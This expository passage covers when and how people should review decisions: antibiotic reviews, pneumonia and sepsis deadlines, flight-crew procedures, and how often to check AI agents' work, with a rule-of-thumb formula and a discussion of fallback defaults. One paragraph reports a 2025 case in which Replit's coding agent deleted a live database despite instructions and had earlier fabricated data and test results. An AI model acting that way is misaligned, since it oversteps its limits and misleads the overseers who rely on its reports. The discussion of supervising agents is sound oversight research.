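A scheduled review does little if the reviewer simply continues the treatment. The ARK-Hospital trial (2023) introduced a package in 39 UK hospitals to make antibiotic reviews more effective. The package included having doctors record at the start whether an infection was possible or probable, which gave the reviewer a reason to reconsider the weaker cases. Antibiotic use fell by about 5% a year relative to the trend the researchers expected without the package, with a confidence interval from almost no change to about 9%. The effects on deaths were weak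 and inconsistent, and the researchers thought the Covid-19 pandemic probably explained them.

Deadlines for starting treatment have also gone wrong. In the early 2000s, US hospitals came under pressure to give patients with pneumonia antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Kanwar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics*, compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia before and after the target was introduced. The share treated within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Other things may have changed at the hospital too, but the target seems to have increased premature closure, with doctors settling on pneumonia sooner in order to meet it.

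The 2021 international guidelines on sepsis avoid some of this by setting different deadlines for different levels of confidence. Doctors should treat within an hour if the patient is in shock or sepsis is likely. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they have up to three hours for a rapid investigation, and should treat if they are still concerned by then.

An automated trigger can raise false alarms on a large scale. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis alert on about 38,000 hospital stays. It fired in 18% of them but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. A hospital that required antibiotics after every alert would have treated thousands of people without sepsis and still been late in treating most of those who had it. An organisation should know how often a trigger fires without cause before attaching a deadline to it.

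### Flight-crew procedures that end in a review

Airlines teach crews to work through unfamiliar problems using acronyms. FOR-DEC, which originated in Germany, stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. T-DODAR, used by several British airlines, stands for time, diagnose, options, decide, assign and review. In the last step of both, the crew checks whether the decision is working, so they can commit to a plan and still change it later. In the first step of T-DODAR, the crew works out how much time there is, so they know how long they can spend on the diagnosis.

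In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) put ten crews of Airbus A330 pilots in a simulator, on a flight across the Atlantic. The aircraft was losing 1.5 kg of fuel a second, but failures in the automatic fuel system made the leak hard to recognise. At a certain point, every crew had enough information to decide to divert, even without a diagnosis. The study measured how much further than necessary each crew then flew. The simulation stopped once a crew had announced its plan, so the researchers calculated the rest of the flight from the aircraft's performance data.

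Crews flew an average of 28% further than the minimum, ranging from 6% for the best crew to 49% for the worst. The extra distance reflects both the choice of airport and the delay in deciding. Some crews waited for further warnings or expected to keep getting help from the faulty automation. The leak drained 450 kg of fuel in five minutes. One crew would have landed with less than that left, and another would have run out before arriving.

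A crew that asked about time first might have set a limit, such as turning towards the nearest suitable airport if they had not found the fault in five minutes. They could have continued the diagnosis on the way. Waiting has little value in this case because flying on gradually removes the choice of airports that diverting early would keep open.

There is little direct evidence that either FOR-DEC or T-DODAR improves outcomes in real emergencies. Mohrmann and colleagues did not test these acronyms, but their results give some reason to doubt that they help. Several crews trusted that following the checklists would resolve the problem, and became more confused as the checklist steps changed the aircraft's configuration. A crew could work through the letters of an acronym with the same trust. The crews that did better assumed the worst, cross-checked each other's actions and understood how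 a fuel system works.

### How often to check an AI agent

People who supervise AI agents also have to decide when to check the agents' work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, reviewed nine agent systems and found that most worked through a whole task before the user checked the result. They also watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the result was wrong, people usually read the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

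This pattern became the basis of a model. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could have occurred. "Confirm" is the time the check takes. "Diagnose" is the time to read steps i + 1 to m, and "redo" is the time to repeat steps m to j, since the agent built them on a mistake. V(k) is the expected time from step k onwards if the later checks come at the best points. A computer can find those points by starting at the final step, where a check is compulsory, and working backwards.

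Forty-eight people recruited from a university supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at the points chosen by the model, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end.

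Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

Every trial in this comparison contained an error, which favours intermediate checks, because checks can only add time to a run without errors. Checks that added 20 seconds to each error-free run and saved 36 seconds on each run with an error would save time overall only if more than about 36% of runs contained an error. The simulated agents got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, so about two-thirds of their runs would have contained an error. But Zhou and colleagues based these figures on agents that are now outdated. An agent that got each step right 99.5% of the time would make an error in only about 6% of 12-step tasks.

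The agent was working for 78% of the measured time. A person who waits at the screen benefits fully from a shorter run, but one who supervises three agents at once, as many of the developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* did, may prefer a longer run with fewer interruptions.

### A rule of thumb for spacing checks

A simplified approximation, much cruder than the model of Zhou and colleagues, shows how the best spacing depends on the agent's reliability. Let c be the cost of a check, p the error rate per step and r the cost of redoing a step. If the user checks every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. An error falls on average about halfway between two checks, so it wastes about k/2 steps, and this costs prk/2 per step. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

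k = √(2c / (pr))

In 1974, John Young derived a formula of the same form for how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes. With c = 30 seconds and r = 10 seconds, the user should check about every 11 steps if p is 0.05, and about every 35 steps if it is 0.005. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs about a third as many checks. The estimate of p can be rough, because doubling the best interval raises the combined time lost by only a quarter.

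The approximation is less accurate when errors are common, and it leaves out the time needed to find the faulty step. It also assumes that a check reveals every error. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An error missed during a check may be harder to find later, because the user believes that everything up to that point is correct.

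The formula also assumes that the agent can redo any step. If step six emails 4,000 customers, the user needs to check after step five, whatever the formula gives. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

### Checking sooner after a mistake

Both calculations treat the error rate as known in advance. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* tests whether an agent's recent mistakes help predict the next one. It models the error rate at any moment as a baseline plus a fading contribution from each past error. For example, an agent that has misread a file may then edit the wrong one and misinterpret the result.

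The researchers fitted models with and without this history to recorded coding sessions, then compared their predictions on 78 other sessions that contained 52 errors. Including the history improved predictions of when errors would occur, making the record about a fifth more likely per error. It also helped on a second set of 9,017 agent decisions, 270 of which failed. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder in ways the models did not capture.

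The cause of the clustering matters little to a supervisor deciding how soon to look again. If a mistake suggests that the error rate has risen from 0.005 to 0.015, the rule of thumb shortens the interval from 35 steps to 20. The paper describes a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, which would have been good grounds for closer supervision.

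The cause matters more when deciding whether to take over. The paper assumes that checking by a person makes an error less likely to lead to others, but its data do not test this. On that assumption, a computer learned when to switch between a person directing the work and the agent working alone. In simulations, the learned policy did better than leaving either in charge throughout. Each handover counted against the policy, which discourages a supervisor from taking control after every slip and giving it back a minute later. The simulations also assumed that the supervisor notices errors promptly. If errors are noticed late, several may accumulate before anyone reacts, which makes steady supervision more valuable relative to waiting for a warning.

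### More choices than yes or no

A supervisor who is unsure about a machine's proposal may stall because both approving and rejecting it seem wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes other options for air traffic controllers who receive an AI recommendation. Besides accepting or overriding it, a controller can modify it, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, temporarily switch off part of the system, or refer the problem to technical staff.

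Several of these choices let the controller act before the question is settled. Suppose the system recommends that an aircraft climb 2,000 feet to avoid another. A controller who doubts the prediction could instruct the pilot to climb 1,000 feet, if that is enough for safe separation, and ask for a report on the weather above. But asking for verification can also become a way to delay while seeming responsible, so the request needs a time limit, like any other check. The framework describes the choices, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether having more of them leads to better or faster decisions.

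### When the supervisor does not answer

All these arrangements need a default in case the supervisor is asleep, busy or undecided. The system can wait, as under management by consent, or proceed, as under management by exception. It can also bring the process to a safe stop.

| Default | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | An insulin pump holds back a mealtime dose until the user enters the meal | The harm grows while nobody acts |
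| Stop safely | An automated car slows to a halt when the driver does not take over | Stopping may itself be dangerous |
| Proceed | An insulin pump adjusts the background dose while the user sleeps | A mistake takes effect without anyone having checked it |

The insulin pump, another example in Gaube and colleagues, uses different defaults for different doses. Waking the user for every small change would make the pump useless, and an error in one small adjustment does limited harm. A mealtime dose is larger and depends on how much the user is about to eat, which the pump cannot measure. Many pumps also suspend insulin when blood sugar falls too low. This is safe for an hour or so, but many hours without insulin can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

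A process can stop safely only if it has a safe state to stay in. Under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to slow down. An air traffic system has no such state, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Its fallback has to be a simpler way of continuing, such as a backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft.

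The agents that Zhou and colleagues reviewed mostly proceeded by default and paused only when they could not continue, for instance when they lacked payment details. This default is wrong for an agent that already has the payment details and is about to make an expensive mistake. Under the Singapore guidance on approving irreversible and high-stakes actions, such an agent would have to wait for approval.

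An automated system that waits indefinitely for a supervisor's answer delays a declaration just as a slow supervisor would, so it should send an important request to a second person after a set time. The log should also distinguish approval from no response. If it records both as consent, an investigator cannot tell whether the supervisor judged the action safe or never saw the request.
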